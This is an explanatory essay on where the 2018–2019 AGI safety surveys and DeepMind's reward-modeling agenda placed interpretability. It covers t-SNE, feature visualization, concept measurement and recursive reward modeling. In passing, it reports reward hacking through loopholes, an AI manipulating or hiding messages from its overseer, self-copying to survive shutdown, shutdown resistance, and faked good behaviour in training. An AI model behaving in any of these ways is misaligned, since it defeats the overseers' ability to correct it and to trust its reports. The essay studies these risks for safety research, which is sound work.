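# Where AGI safety surveys and research agendas of 2018 and 2019 placed interpretability

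## What were these surveys and agendas, and what did they mean by interpretability?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that equals or exceeds humans in a wide variety of cognitive tasks. No such system existed in 2018, when even the best programs handled narrow jobs such as board games. AGI safety is the study of what could go wrong with such a system and how to build one that does what people want. In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) gave two reasons for starting this work early. One was precaution, just as a city may put up earthquake-safe buildings even where earthquakes are unlikely. The other was scientific interest in how people could control machines more intelligent than themselves.

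Interpretability research aims to explain, in terms a person can understand, what a trained model has learned and how it reaches its outputs. Much of this work came from machine learning researchers with no special interest in AGI, so anyone writing an overview of AGI safety had to decide whether to include it and what it was for.

### A small field and its guides

In *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, Shah (2019) guessed that most of the field's technical researchers and most of those working on strategy and policy would together number between 100 and 200. They worked at a handful of places, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the Australian National University, Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), DeepMind and OpenAI. Several of these groups had published their own lists of open problems, often with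 different names for the same thing, and Everitt and colleagues drew a diagram to show which entries matched. The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 2)* (2019) opens with the complaint that it was hard to get an overview of the research.

There were four kinds of document. One was the literature survey, which reports what researchers have done. Everitt, Lea and Hutter, all at the Australian National University, dated their survey May 2018 and intended it as an accessible, up-to-date collection of references. The last extensive survey, by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, was then four years old.

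A research agenda proposes what people should do next. In November 2018, Leike, Krueger and colleagues set out DeepMind's agenda in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They wrote for machine learning researchers and stressed that experiments could begin at once with existing games and simulated environments.

Rohin Shah's *Alignment Newsletter* (2018) summarized recent work and gave his opinions on it. It came out of a seminar at CHAI, where someone suggested that members take turns collecting new papers for each other. Shah, a doctoral student who already did this for himself, volunteered to do it for everyone. He ran the newsletter inside the center for a little under two months and sent out the first public issue on April 9, 2018. His first aim, as he recalled in the *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, was to tell technical safety researchers what to read. He knew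 it could also let newcomers build up knowledge without a mentor, but he did not expect that benefit to be very large, and a year later he was less sure how much it mattered. By then the newsletter had 889 subscribers, more than four times his upper guess for the size of the field.

Shah was somewhat worried about the newsletter's reach. Nearly everyone in the field read it, and he could imagine them all adopting a belief because it had appeared there, then each taking the others' agreement as further evidence. He thought the risk was small for any single idea but larger for themes he repeated often.

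Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* is a yearly review of the field's output, covering 2019 and some of 2018. He chose from roughly 500 articles and linked to more than 300 of them. The review has a short version of about 1,600 words and a long one of about 8,300. The newsletter also pointed readers to an end-of-year comparison of AI safety charities.

These documents were not written independently, so where they agree about interpretability, the agreement counts for less than four separate opinions would. Everitt is an author of both the survey and the DeepMind agenda, and the agenda refers readers to the survey for a fuller review of the literature. Shah wrote the newsletter and one of the reviews, and he thanked Everitt and Leike for their help with the review.

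### Rewards and policies

Everitt and colleagues called reinforcement learning the most promising framework at the time for developing AGI, and Leike and colleagues framed their whole agenda in terms of it. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment step by step. At each step it takes an action, then receives an observation and a number called the reward. In a video game, for example, the action might be a joystick movement and the observation might be the next screen. The reward function is the rule that determines the reward.

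The policy is the part of the agent that chooses its actions. Leike and colleagues define it as a mapping from the history so far, meaning every past action and observation, to a probability distribution over the next action. Training changes the policy so that it collects as much reward as possible, often with later rewards counting for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the agent maximizes the expected value of

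$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. If γ is 0.9, a point that the agent earns ten steps from now is worth about 0.35 of a point today.

An agent can misbehave because of a problem in its reward function or in its policy. Everitt and colleagues retell the case of a boat-racing agent that went in circles and crashed into obstacles instead of winning the race. Its designers had got the reward function subtly wrong, and the policy was not at fault. In other cases the reward function is right but the policy still fails, for instance because training stopped too soon or because the agent meets a situation unlike any it trained on.

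By 2018 the policy was usually a deep neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose many numbers are set by training. Nobody writes out its rules for people to read. In reward modeling, the method at the center of the DeepMind agenda, the reward function is also a learned model, trained on a user's feedback, so anyone who wants to understand such an agent has two trained models to explain.

### Interpretability, intelligibility, explanation, transparency

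Leike and colleagues took their definition from Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, who in 2017 described interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in terms a human understands. Leike and colleagues added that widely used deep networks were mostly black boxes, but saw reason to hope that researchers could make them more transparent. Transparency in this sense comes in degrees, and interpretability research increases it.

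Everitt and colleagues used the word "intelligibility" and asked how people can build agents whose decisions they can understand. They connected this with two problems from earlier agendas: "explainable decisions", from a group at Berkeley, and MIRI's "informed oversight", which Leike and colleagues describe as building systems that help explain outcomes.

Intelligibility and interpretability overlap but are not the same. Intelligibility is a property that a designer wants an agent to have, and there may be ways to get it without studying a network. Leike and colleagues suggest splitting the policy into a part that writes a plan a person can read, such as a recipe or a business plan, and a part that carries out the plan once the user has approved it. The user would then understand what the agent is about to do, but the network that wrote the plan would remain unexplained. Leike and colleagues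 discuss this idea under design choices, separately from interpretability.

Explanation is the loosest of the four words, since an explanation can be false. Leike and colleagues consider training a reward model to describe in ordinary language what it represents, with the condition that it should not produce rationalizations, which are plausible accounts that do not match what the model computes. Interpretability requires an account that is both true of the model and easy to follow. A false but fluent explanation could be worse than none, because it would increase trust without good reason.

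### Two techniques from the time

Both 2018 papers cite the same study, in which Tom Zahavy, Nir Ben-Zrihem and Shie Mannor applied a method called t-SNE to DQN, a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games from the screen image.

The last hidden layer of DQN has 512 units. For every screen that the network processes, each unit puts out one number, its activation, so each screen becomes a list of 512 numbers: a point in a space that nobody can picture. t-SNE assigns every such point a place on a flat page. For each pair of screens $i$ and $j$ it computes a similarity $p_{ij}$ from the distance between the two lists, and a similarity $q_{ij}$ from the distance between the two places on the page. It then shifts the places around to make

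$$\sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

as small as it can. Screens that produce nearly the same activations end up side by side.

Suppose a researcher plots ten thousand screens from *Breakout*, a game in which the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall, and finds a clump made up entirely of screens where the ball is behind the wall. The network then treats those screens as a distinct group, although no programmer defined that group. But the researcher names the clumps by eye, the distance between far-apart clumps means little, and a clump doesn't prove that the network uses the distinction when it picks a move.

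The other technique, feature visualization, generates an input that strongly activates a single unit. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2017 article by Chris Olah and colleagues on image classifiers. Leike and colleagues cite the 2018 follow-up, in which Olah's group combined several visualization techniques in one interactive display.

The procedure starts with an image of random noise. For each pixel, the program computes whether a slightly brighter value would raise the unit's activation. It then adjusts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats these steps many times. The goal is to find the image $x$ that maximizes $a(x) - \lambda R(x)$, where $a(x)$ is the activation, $R(x)$ is a penalty on images that look like static, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

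Suppose a unit takes two neighboring pixels and outputs the brightness of the left one minus the brightness of the right one. A researcher who starts with two gray pixels and repeatedly adjusts them to increase the output ends with a white pixel on the left and a black one on the right. So the unit detects an edge that runs from light to dark. For a unit deep inside a real classifier, the same procedure may produce a picture full of dog snouts or car wheels, from which the researcher infers what the unit has learned to detect. The picture shows what activates the unit most strongly, but not its weaker triggers or what the rest of the network does with its output.

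Much more work is needed to get from either result to a statement about what an agent is trying to achieve, the kind that matters most for AGI safety.

### Core direction or support for trust

People who value interpretability may want it for different purposes. Some may see it as a core direction, meaning that a plan for a safe system would fail without it. Others may see it as support for trust, meaning that it gives evidence that a system made safe by other means is actually safe.

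A company might train a delivery robot on ratings from its users. If the users rate only what the robot does, and engineers inspect its network afterwards for signs of trouble, then interpretability is a support for trust. Without the inspection, training would produce the same robot, and the engineers would just know less about it. If the users also rate the robot's reasons, then interpretability is a core direction, because they can rate those reasons only if somebody can get the true ones out of the network. If nobody can, the plan loses part of the signal that was meant to make the robot safe.

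When a plan makes release depend on evidence, interpretability can become indispensable even though it does nothing to train the agent. Leike and colleagues hold that developers must provide evidence that their agents are sufficiently aligned (that is, that they act as the user intends), and they name interpretability as one of five ways to get it. Losing any one of the five would weaken the case, but if the other four could not provide the evidence, developers would need interpretability.

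Four checks help to tell which job a document's authors had in mind.

1. Does interpretability have its own heading? The heading may use another word, such as intelligibility. The title of the chapter above it matters too, since a chapter on how to make agents safe implies a different job from a chapter on how to become confident that they are.
2. What share of the text does it get, or, in a newsletter, what share of the items?
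3. Do the authors name a failure that interpretability would prevent, and say how? "It is good to understand our systems" names none. A better answer would be that a model might behave well in training only because it pursues a different goal and expects good behavior to serve that goal, that tests of its behavior would miss this, and that an examination of its internals might catch it.
4. Would the plan fail without it?

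The fourth check needs care because not every document contains a plan. A survey has none of its own, so the check applies to each design idea it describes. Leike and colleagues do have a proposal, but they warn that it is not a plan that would achieve alignment if carried out. They offer it as a set of research questions that would settle whether reward modeling can scale. For their agenda, the check is whether the proposed method could still use a user's feedback to produce a well-behaved agent without interpretability.

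The first two checks are easy to apply but provide weak evidence. Shah says in his review that he barely touched on interpretability because he had not been following the research and could not have summarized it well. He also warns that he ordered his topics to bring out connections, not by importance. In the newsletter, he often left out good work on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of agents that MIRI pursued, because he found it hard to understand.

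Surveys have a similar bias toward whatever researchers have already published. Everitt and colleagues count security among the main problems of AGI, but their section on solutions to it has only two short paragraphs, both on errors that small changes to an input can cause. They also suggest that the biggest safety problem may be one that nobody has thought of yet, which no survey could cover. The same bias could give interpretability extra space. Researchers outside AGI safety were publishing on it for their own reasons, so a survey could include a full section on their papers even if the people writing it did not think the topic central.

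## Where did the 2018 AGI Safety Literature Review put interpretability?

Everitt and colleagues gave interpretability its own heading, "Intelligibility", with one paragraph under it. They did so in large part because of how they built their list of problems.

### Seven clusters from other people's lists

By 2018 several organizations had published lists of what could go wrong with AGI or with AI in general. Everitt and colleagues compared six of them. One came from the Future of Life Institute, two from MIRI (on mathematical foundations and on machine learning), and one each from a group led by OpenAI, from DeepMind and from UC Berkeley. The Australian National University, CHAI and the Future of Humanity Institute had no such list, so the survey's authors inferred one from their recent papers. In a diagram they joined the entries that matched, and in the text they described seven clusters:

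- value specification: how to get an AGI to work towards the right goals;
- reliability: how to make it go on pursuing them;
- corrigibility: whether it will cooperate when people try to correct a mistake in its design;
- security: how to make it robust against adversaries;
- safe learning: how it can avoid fatal mistakes while it is still learning;
- intelligibility: how to build agents whose decisions people can understand;
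- societal consequences: the legal, economic, political and military effects.

A second list holds problems that had received less attention, such as an AGI starting copies of itself on other machines, which might keep running after its shutdown. Problems got onto the main list because several groups had raised them, regardless of how much harm they might do, so intelligibility's place there doesn't show how important it is.

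Everitt and colleagues list two such groups for intelligibility, Berkeley and MIRI, and remark that DeepMind was also working on it. They note that the Berkeley agenda has almost no remaining connection to AGI. They take nothing for this cluster from the OpenAI-led agenda, although they cite work on feature visualization by Chris Olah, one of that agenda's authors.

### Explainable decisions and informed oversight

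In *A Berkeley View of Systems Challenges for AI*, Stoica, Song and colleagues (2017) proposed nine lines of research for people who build the software and hardware that AI runs on, including one on explainable decisions. They wanted users to be able to find out which properties of an input caused an output, and how changing the input would change the output. For example, a doctor might want to know which feature of an organ in an X-ray led to a diagnosis, and whether a slightly different shape would have changed the diagnosis.

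Stoica and colleagues' main tool was a faithful recording of the computation, which engineers can replay with altered inputs. If a video security system raises a false alarm, engineers can find the part of the picture that triggered it by masking regions until the alarm signal weakens. They don't need to look inside the network to do this. Stoica and colleagues gave legal and regulatory reasons for the work and named healthcare and security as the pressing cases. They also distinguished "explainable" from "interpretable", which meant that an expert can understand the output in the terms of their field.

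Informed oversight comes from MIRI's machine learning agenda. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a MIRI talk that summarizes the agenda, gives the example of an AI system that writes stories and receives a reward from a human reader. The reward works only if the reader understands the story well enough to score it correctly. A system much smarter than the reader might manipulate the reader into giving a bad story a high score. A weaker system might plagiarize, since copying a text is easier than finding out where it came from. It might also hide a message in the story, and the effort of detecting such a message could grow far faster than the effort of hiding it.

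The proposed remedy is to train the system to produce a report along with the story, so that the overseer can judge the story better. One worry, which came up after the talk, is that the report may be as misleading as the story.

MIRI saw informed oversight as a remedy for a specific failure, in which an overseer rewards bad work because he cannot see what is wrong with it. That failure falls under the survey's category of value specification. Everitt and colleagues grouped informed oversight with explainable decisions, keeping the general aim of making agents understandable but leaving out the failure.

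### What Psychlab did

The six-sentence paragraph on intelligibility opens with the remark that it is notoriously hard to know exactly what a deep network has learned, and that researchers had recently made some progress. The rest covers six works, starting with DeepMind's Psychlab.

*Psychlab* (Leibo, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues, 2018) is a psychology laboratory inside a 3D game world. It gives an agent tests that psychologists have used on people and monkeys for decades. The agent faces a large simulated computer screen and answers by turning its gaze to one object or another. The agent tested was UNREAL, one of the best of its day, which saw the world as an 84-by-84-pixel image.

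In the eyesight test, UNREAL had to identify which way the gap in a letter C pointed, at smaller and smaller sizes. It did worse than a human who looked at the same coarse image, so the image contained information that the agent failed to use. It scored no better than chance on three other tasks: judging which way a cloud of dots was moving, noticing a change between two displays, and keeping track of several moving objects. Leibo and colleagues concluded that UNREAL was poor at combining information over time, even though its network had a memory component. The human scores came from one person, an author of the paper, so the comparisons are rough.

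The most useful finding came from a pointing task. UNREAL learned to look at a letter E much faster when the letter was large. The team then showed it two objects, one worth 2 points and the other worth 1. When the objects were the same size, UNREAL tended to learn to pick the better one. When the 1-point object was larger, it tended to settle on that one and so collected half the available points.

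Leibo and colleagues suspected a feature of the network's design. UNREAL processes images with a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image. When training adjusts one of these weights $w$, it adds up the contributions from all positions $p$:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \sum_{p} g_p$$

Here $L$ is the training error and $g_p$ is the contribution from position $p$. An object twice as wide and twice as tall covers about four times as many positions. If each position contributes equally, the adjustment is about four times as large, and the agent learns about that object faster.

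If that was right, enlarging whatever the agent looks at should help it. The team rendered the game at 168 by 168 pixels and shrank it back to 84 by 84, keeping more pixels near the center than at the edges to roughly imitate the human eye. UNREAL then scored higher on all eight laser tag levels, where players tend to center their gaze on their targets.

To build a better laser tag player, the researchers found an oddity in the agent's behavior, explained it from what they knew of the network's design, and tested a prediction. They did not examine what the trained network had learned internally. The work helps people understand an agent, so it fits the survey's heading, but it is only loosely interpretability in the sense of explaining how a trained model reaches its outputs. The explanation also remains a conjecture, because a magnified center would help with aiming under almost any explanation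 of why large objects are easier to learn about.

### What Zahavy's group found in DQN

The next work in the paragraph, *Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Baram and Mannor, 2016), does examine the network's internals. It describes the t-SNE study of DQN at length. Zahavy, Baram and Mannor recorded the activations of the last hidden layer for 120,000 game states, mapped them with t-SNE, and colored the points by facts such as the position of the ball or the number of lives left. Clicking a point brought up the game screen and a saliency map, an overlay that marks the pixels with the most effect on the network's estimate of future reward.

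In *Breakout*, the map confirmed that the agent used a two-stage strategy. It first dug a tunnel through the left side of the wall, and the states from this stage formed clusters that it left only when the tunnel was finished. It then kept the ball above the bricks for as long as it could. DQN scored about 450 of a possible 896 points, roughly the value of one full wall, and did poorly on the second wall. The second screen looks the same as the first except for the score, and the saliency maps showed that DQN's estimates depended on the score pixels. Zahavy and colleagues suspected that it had tied what it learned to those digits, and they suggested training an agent that cannot see them.

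In *Seaquest* the player steers a submarine, shoots enemies and rescues divers before the oxygen runs out. DQN scored about 5,000 points, while human experts scored about 100,000. The study found that DQN sometimes mistook a diver for an enemy and shot at it. It also never picked up more than two divers, although the large bonus requires six.

The *Pacman* example is the most relevant to safety. DQN's designers clip every reward to the range from −1 to 1 to keep training stable. A bonus box, the most valuable object in the game at 100 points, therefore counts for no more than an ordinary brick worth 1. On the map, states with a bonus box in view had lower estimated value. Zahavy and colleagues attributed this to the clipping, which kept the agent from learning how much the box was worth in the game.

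These findings depend partly on human judgment, because a person chose the features and named the clusters. To reduce that dependence, the team wrote an algorithm that groups the states automatically and treats each move between groups as a skill. None of 10,000 models built on random groupings scored better than the one they selected. Some of the flaws would have been plain to anyone who watched the agent play. The reliance on the score display is harder to spot by watching, since a viewer would see the agent fail on the second wall but not why. Zahavy and colleagues presented their tools as a way to understand and debug game-playing networks, and did not write about AGI.

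The remaining works concern networks that take no actions. One, which Everitt and colleagues call beautiful, is the article by Olah's group on feature visualization in image classifiers. The review covers the other three, on text and speech, in a single sentence. In one of these, David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola proposed a causal framework for explaining the predictions of models that turn one sequence into another. Of the works in the review's paragraph, it comes closest to the causal questions that Stoica's group wanted to answer. In another, Yonatan Belinkov and James Glass analyzed the internal representations of speech recognition systems. Nothing in the review's paragraph meets MIRI's request for a system that reports on its own actions.

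### How much room it got

The chapter on design ideas for safe AGI has seven parts. The word counts below include citations and are approximate.

| Part | Words | Share of chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Value specification | 2,030 | 59% |
| Reliability | 300 | 9% |
| Corrigibility | 340 | 10% |
| Security | 125 | 4% |
| Intelligibility | 135 | 4% |
| Safe learning | 180 | 5% |
| Other | 330 | 10% |

The part on value specification has about fifteen times as many words as the part on intelligibility, and covers reward learning, side effects, moral theory, links to economics and designs modeled on the human brain. The other parts are also short by comparison. Security, which is not a minor problem, gets slightly less space than intelligibility. These lengths suggest that the review treated getting the goals right as the center of the field, but they don't show that it ranked intelligibility below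 the topics of the other short parts.

The rest of the survey adds very little about intelligibility. Early on, Everitt and colleagues warn that even with the blueprint of an AGI, people might struggle to understand and predict its behavior. They use this to explain why theorists need good abstract models of AGI, though it could also have served as the argument for intelligibility. The chapter on public policy mentions the European Union's new transparency rules for algorithmic decisions in half a sentence and doesn't connect them to intelligibility, even though regulation was one of the Berkeley group's reasons for wanting explanations. The conclusion does not mention intelligibility.

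### Sorting by problem or by method

Other parts of the chapter tie their methods to a failure. The part on corrigibility describes three families of methods for preventing an agent from resisting shutdown. The part on safe learning describes agents like DQN, which makes about a million fatal mistakes in training, and one remedy is a second network that blocks actions it classes as catastrophic. The paragraph on intelligibility explains that networks are hard to understand and that researchers are getting better at understanding them, but it doesn't describe what would go wrong if that progress stopped.

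Everitt and colleagues put some work with the same purpose elsewhere in the chapter. They discuss debate, a proposal by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, under value specification. In debate, two AI systems argue over which option is better and point out flaws in each other's case so that a person can judge more accurately, which is very close to informed oversight. Under corrigibility, Everitt and colleagues describe a proposal to monitor an agent continually on simulated ethics tests, a method similar to Psychlab's. Under security, they report what they call a breakthrough by Guy Katz and colleagues, whose algorithm verified the behavior of networks with 300 units in 8 layers and gave some insight into how the networks behave in important regions of their input.

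One possible reason is that the chapter is arranged by problem, which suits a method that solves one problem, whereas interpretability might help with several. The *Pacman* finding is about a distorted reward, which makes it a small case of value specification. Interpretability might also help with reliability. The survey reports a result, by Everitt and others, that an agent has no incentive to change its own goals if three assumptions hold, one of them being that it evaluates future scenarios by its current goals. With a trained network, someone might have to look inside to find out whether that is true. Once "we can't understand it" is listed as a separate problem, understanding becomes a goal in itself, and these other uses are easily overlooked.

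The AGI Safety Literature Review discusses cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent works out a person's preferences while the two act together, under both value specification and corrigibility. It appears under corrigibility because Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had shown that, under some assumptions, an agent unsure of its goals will take a shutdown as evidence that being off is better. Interpretability had no comparable result on shutdown or reward corruption. The review's sorting obscured how interpretability might help with those problems, which was defensible for a literature review in 2018, though a cross-reference or two would have taken little space.

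*Giving AIs safe motivations*, a later essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also sets out core problems but keeps them separate from the tools. It treats interpretability as one of several approaches to transparency, alongside building more transparent agents out of parts that remain black boxes, and applies these tools at successive steps of a plan. Because the essay connects the tools to the problems they are meant to address, interpretability has a role in dealing with failures such as an AI that fakes good behavior and so spoils the evidence about what it would do later.

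Most of the survey's own design ideas would not fail without interpretability. An agent can learn from a person who compares short video clips of its behavior, without anyone reading its network. Nor does anyone have to read the network to alter a reward function so that an agent is indifferent to shutdown, or to confine a system to answering questions. The doubtful cases are debate and Paul Christiano's approval-directed agents, which choose the actions a person would approve of. Both depend on a human whose judgments are accurate, which was MIRI's concern when it asked for informed oversight. In debate, the opposing system helps the human judge. For approval-directed agents, Christiano and Ajeya Cotra suggested a hierarchy in which AI assistants improve the judgment of the person at the top. Neither solution uses any of the techniques in the paragraph on intelligibility.

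## What job did DeepMind's 2018 reward-modeling agenda give interpretability?

Six months after the survey by Everitt and colleagues, Everitt co-authored a research agenda with Leike and others that proposes its own method. Leike and colleagues discuss interpretability mainly in a late section on how people could come to trust an agent that the method has already made safe. They also mention it briefly a few times when describing the method itself. How much we can conclude from those mentions depends on how the method works.

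### Learning the reward from a user

Game-playing agents learn from the score, but most useful tasks don't have one. A person who wants an assistant to answer email can tell a good reply from a bad one but could not write a rule that scores every possible reply. Leike and colleagues propose training a network, called the reward model, to learn the rule. The user watches the agent and gives feedback, from which the reward model learns to predict how well a behavior fits what the user wants. Reinforcement learning trains the agent to maximize this predicted reward. The reward model and the agent train at the same time, so the user can correct the reward model when the agent starts to exploit a mistake in it.

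A team from DeepMind and OpenAI had just tried this on nine Atari games, with the score hidden from the agent. As Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, describe it, an annotator looked at pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long, and picked the one closer to the goal of the game. The reward model gave every screen a number. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the totals for the two clips, the predicted probability that the annotator prefers the first clip is

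$$\hat{P} = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

If the reward totals $R_1$ and $R_2$ are 2 and 1, the predicted chance that the annotator prefers the first clip is 73%. If the annotator picks the second clip, training lowers $R_1$ and raises $R_2$. The longest schedule used 6,800 comparisons, and the agent started by imitating recorded human play. The agent beat imitation alone in seven of the nine games and outscored the human demonstrator in two.

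Nobody in this experiment looked inside the agent to train it. The human annotators were contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning, and Ibarz and colleagues told them to judge only the outcome they could see in the clips. In most runs, a program replaced the annotators and chose whichever clip earned more points in the real game.

The approach rests on two assumptions. The first is that a program can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. Leike and colleagues find this plausible because most people can work out what others want, and because networks have learned other concepts that are hard to define, such as the visual difference between a cat and a dog. The second is that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. They compare this to finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once, which can take exponentially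 long with known algorithms, although checking a proposed trip is quick.

The agenda concedes that judging an answer may be as hard as finding it when the agent outputs only "yes" or "no". According to the agenda, judging becomes easier than finding again if the user also asks for an explanation, because people usually find it easier to check an explanation than to come up with one. But this explanation is one more output for the user to grade. It would serve even if it didn't reflect how the agent reached its answer, as long as the argument was sound, so this use of explanations needs no interpretability research.

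### Agents that help the user judge

Some outcomes are too hard for a person to judge unaided. Leike and colleagues mention machine code, a folded protein, and the release of a new gene into an ecosystem, which may take years to show its effects. They propose recursive reward modeling. The user trains an agent, $A_1$, with ordinary feedback on the fairly narrow task of helping the user evaluate the work of a more capable agent, $A_2$. Once $A_2$ is trained on this better feedback, a version of it can help the user evaluate $A_3$, and so on.

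One of the agenda's examples is an agent that writes a fantasy novel. A user who had to read every draft in full could not give much feedback, so helpers summarize the plot, check the spelling, follow the characters' development and assess the flow of the prose. Most educated people could do each of these jobs, though few could write the novel.

The agenda also explains the gain from helper agents with a formula from logic. In ordinary reward modeling, the agent looks for some behavior $x$ that satisfies the user, written $\exists x.\,\varphi(x)$, or "there is an $x$ that passes the test". With one helper, the problem becomes $\exists x \forall y.\,\varphi(x,y)$, or "there is an $x$ that passes the test whatever $y$ is". $A_2$ proposes $x$, $A_1$ responds with $y$ (for instance, the most damaging objection it can find), and the user judges the two together. Each further level adds another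 alternation between $\exists$ and $\forall$, and mathematicians can write nearly every statement they care about with a finite number of these alternations.

The scheme requires the helper's task to be simpler than the task of the agent it helps to judge. The evaluation must also cover every aspect of the outcome, because the new agent may do anything with an aspect that nobody checks. Finally, errors must not grow from one level to the next, and Leike and colleagues leave open whether this condition holds. If errors stay bounded and reward modeling works at each step, they think one could argue that the whole chain works, much as in a proof by mathematical induction.

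### Five challenges and ten approaches

Leike and colleagues list five challenges that could stop reward modeling from scaling, and match them to ten approaches that might help.

| Challenge | What could go wrong | Approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of feedback | Users can't afford enough feedback to make the reward model accurate | Online feedback, existing data, hierarchical feedback, natural language, uncertainty estimates, inductive bias |
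| Feedback distribution | The reward model is wrong about situations unlike those in its training data | Online feedback, natural language, uncertainty estimates, inductive bias |
| Reward hacking | The agent collects reward through a loophole | Online feedback, off-policy feedback, model-based reinforcement learning, side-constraints, adversarial training |
| Unacceptable outcomes | A single mistake costs too much for the agent to learn from it | Off-policy feedback, model-based reinforcement learning, side-constraints, adversarial training |
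| Reward-result gap | The reward model is right, but the agent's behavior does not match it | Adversarial training, uncertainty estimates, inductive bias |

Online feedback means the user keeps rating behavior while the agent trains. Off-policy feedback covers situations the agent has never reached, such as an email it should never write. Existing data includes films and books, which contain a lot of information about what people want. Leike and colleagues estimate that annotating all the longer films in a large online database would cost about $50 million. With hierarchical feedback, the user rates details and the overall result separately. A model-based agent predicts an action's consequences and scores them with the reward model before acting. Side-constraints block some actions outright. In adversarial training, agents search for weaknesses in the reward model. Uncertainty estimates show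 when the agent should ask a person. Inductive bias is a network's built-in tendency to generalize one way rather than another.

Interpretability is in neither list. The omission is most noticeable for reward hacking, which Leike and colleagues call "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling". They reprint results from Ibarz and colleagues, who froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The model's reward kept rising while the actual game score collapsed, because the agent had found a loophole and no user was correcting the model any more. Someone who could read the reward model might have found the loophole first. With the approaches in the table, an agent has to stumble on the loophole or search for it before the user can see the bad result and rate it down.

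The entry for natural language shows the same choice on a smaller scale. The table lists it as a way to reduce the amount of feedback and help the reward model generalize. Leike and colleagues write in the text that it might also make the reward model much easier to interpret, but the table omits this benefit because none of the five challenges is a lack of understanding.

### Trust after the method has worked

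Leike and colleagues begin the section "Establishing trust" by supposing that researchers can train agents to behave as users intend. People would still need to find out whether a particular agent does, so Leike and colleagues propose safety certificates, evidence that could convince a third party to trust a system. A developer could use a certificate to show regulators that it has complied with the rules, or competitors that it isn't cutting corners, which might ease some of the pressure in a race. A certificate might be a score on a secret test kept by an outside body, a formal proof that a computer can check, or evidence of "interpretability properties", which they don't specify.

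The five avenues to trust are design choices, testing, interpretability, formal verification and theoretical guarantees. A design choice can make a system easier to trust before anyone examines it. For example, separating the reward model from the policy lets people examine what the agent is rewarded for without understanding everything it does. Developers can test the agent on data and simulated environments held out from training, or have an attacker try to make it misbehave.

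Formal verification means proving that a network has some property for every input in a given range. By late 2018 researchers had done this for networks with more than a million parameters, and Leike and colleagues hoped to verify, for example, that an agent does not interfere with its off-switch. But the proof needs an exact statement of the property. If that statement is a learned model, the proof is only as reliable as that model, and a network trained to pass verification may exploit the model's loopholes. Theoretical guarantees would be mathematical limits on how badly a learning algorithm can do, but Leike and colleagues write that there was "a dire lack" of them for the deep networks in common use.

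The paragraph on interpretability has about 160 words, counting citations, which makes it longer than the ones on testing and theoretical guarantees and shorter than those on design choices and verification. It gives Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition of interpretability, then lists examples of progress, including the t-SNE maps of DQN and the displays by Olah's group. Four other examples show what "more transparent" meant in practice.

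- Sam Greydanus and colleagues studied what Atari agents attend to. They blurred one small patch of the screen at a time and measured how much the agent's output changed.
- Been Kim and colleagues measured how strongly a classifier depends on a concept that people use, such as stripes.
- Jacob Andreas and colleagues worked with agents that cooperate by sending each other lists of numbers. They translated a message by looking for a phrase, from people doing the same task, that would lead a listener to the same beliefs about the situation.
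- Isaac Lage and colleagues put people into the search for a model. Among models that predicted about equally well, they favored the ones whose predictions people could work out fastest.

Kim's method is the easiest to turn into a number. The researcher collects pictures of striped things and random pictures, and records the activations of one layer of the network for each. A simple classifier that separates the two sets gives a direction $v$ in the space of activations that points towards "striped". For a picture $x$ of a zebra, the researcher then computes

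$$S(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v$$

where $f(x)$ is the list of activations and $h$ turns it into the network's score for "zebra". $S(x)$ is positive if a small step towards "striped" raises the score. If it is positive for 90 of 100 zebra pictures, stripes probably matter to how the network recognizes zebras. The method only answers questions about concepts that the researcher thought of. A reward model that had latched on to something nobody would think to test would pass.

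Leike and colleagues call this work preliminary, and none of it could have supported a certificate in 2018. A map of what an Atari agent attends to wouldn't show a regulator whether the agent will do as its user intends. In their paragraph on interpretability, Leike and colleagues also don't name a failure that such work would prevent, and neither does the AGI Safety Literature Review in its paragraph on intelligibility. But the agenda's paragraph on formal verification lists off-switches and side effects as things to check.

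### The evidence from nine Atari games

The only data in the section on trust are behavioral. Leike and colleagues reprint plots from the Atari experiment that compare the reward model's output with the real game score, averaged over 1,000 steps at a time. If the reward model were fully aligned, all the points would fall on a straight line. Its outputs need not equal the scores, because a model trained only on comparisons has an arbitrary scale. The points come close to a line in some games, including *Beamrider*, *Hero* and *Q\*bert*, but alignment is poor in others, such as *Private Eye*, *Breakout* and *Montezuma's Revenge*.

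In *Private Eye*, adding preference feedback to imitation made the agent much worse, unless the team also used the demonstrations to label clips automatically. The plot fits that result, since maximizing a badly aligned reward does not necessarily improve an agent's play.

These plots are a good test of a reward model when the true score exists, which is partly why Ibarz and colleagues chose Atari. An email assistant has no true score, so developers would have to test its reward model on feedback held back from training, which contains the user's own errors. The plots also show that the reward model for *Breakout* went wrong, but not what it responds to in place of points. Finding that out would require one of the methods from the interpretability paragraph, and neither paper reports applying one to the misaligned reward models. Those models would have made a good first case, because researchers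 knew which ones had failed and could have checked any explanation against the game's rules.

### Interpretability inside the method

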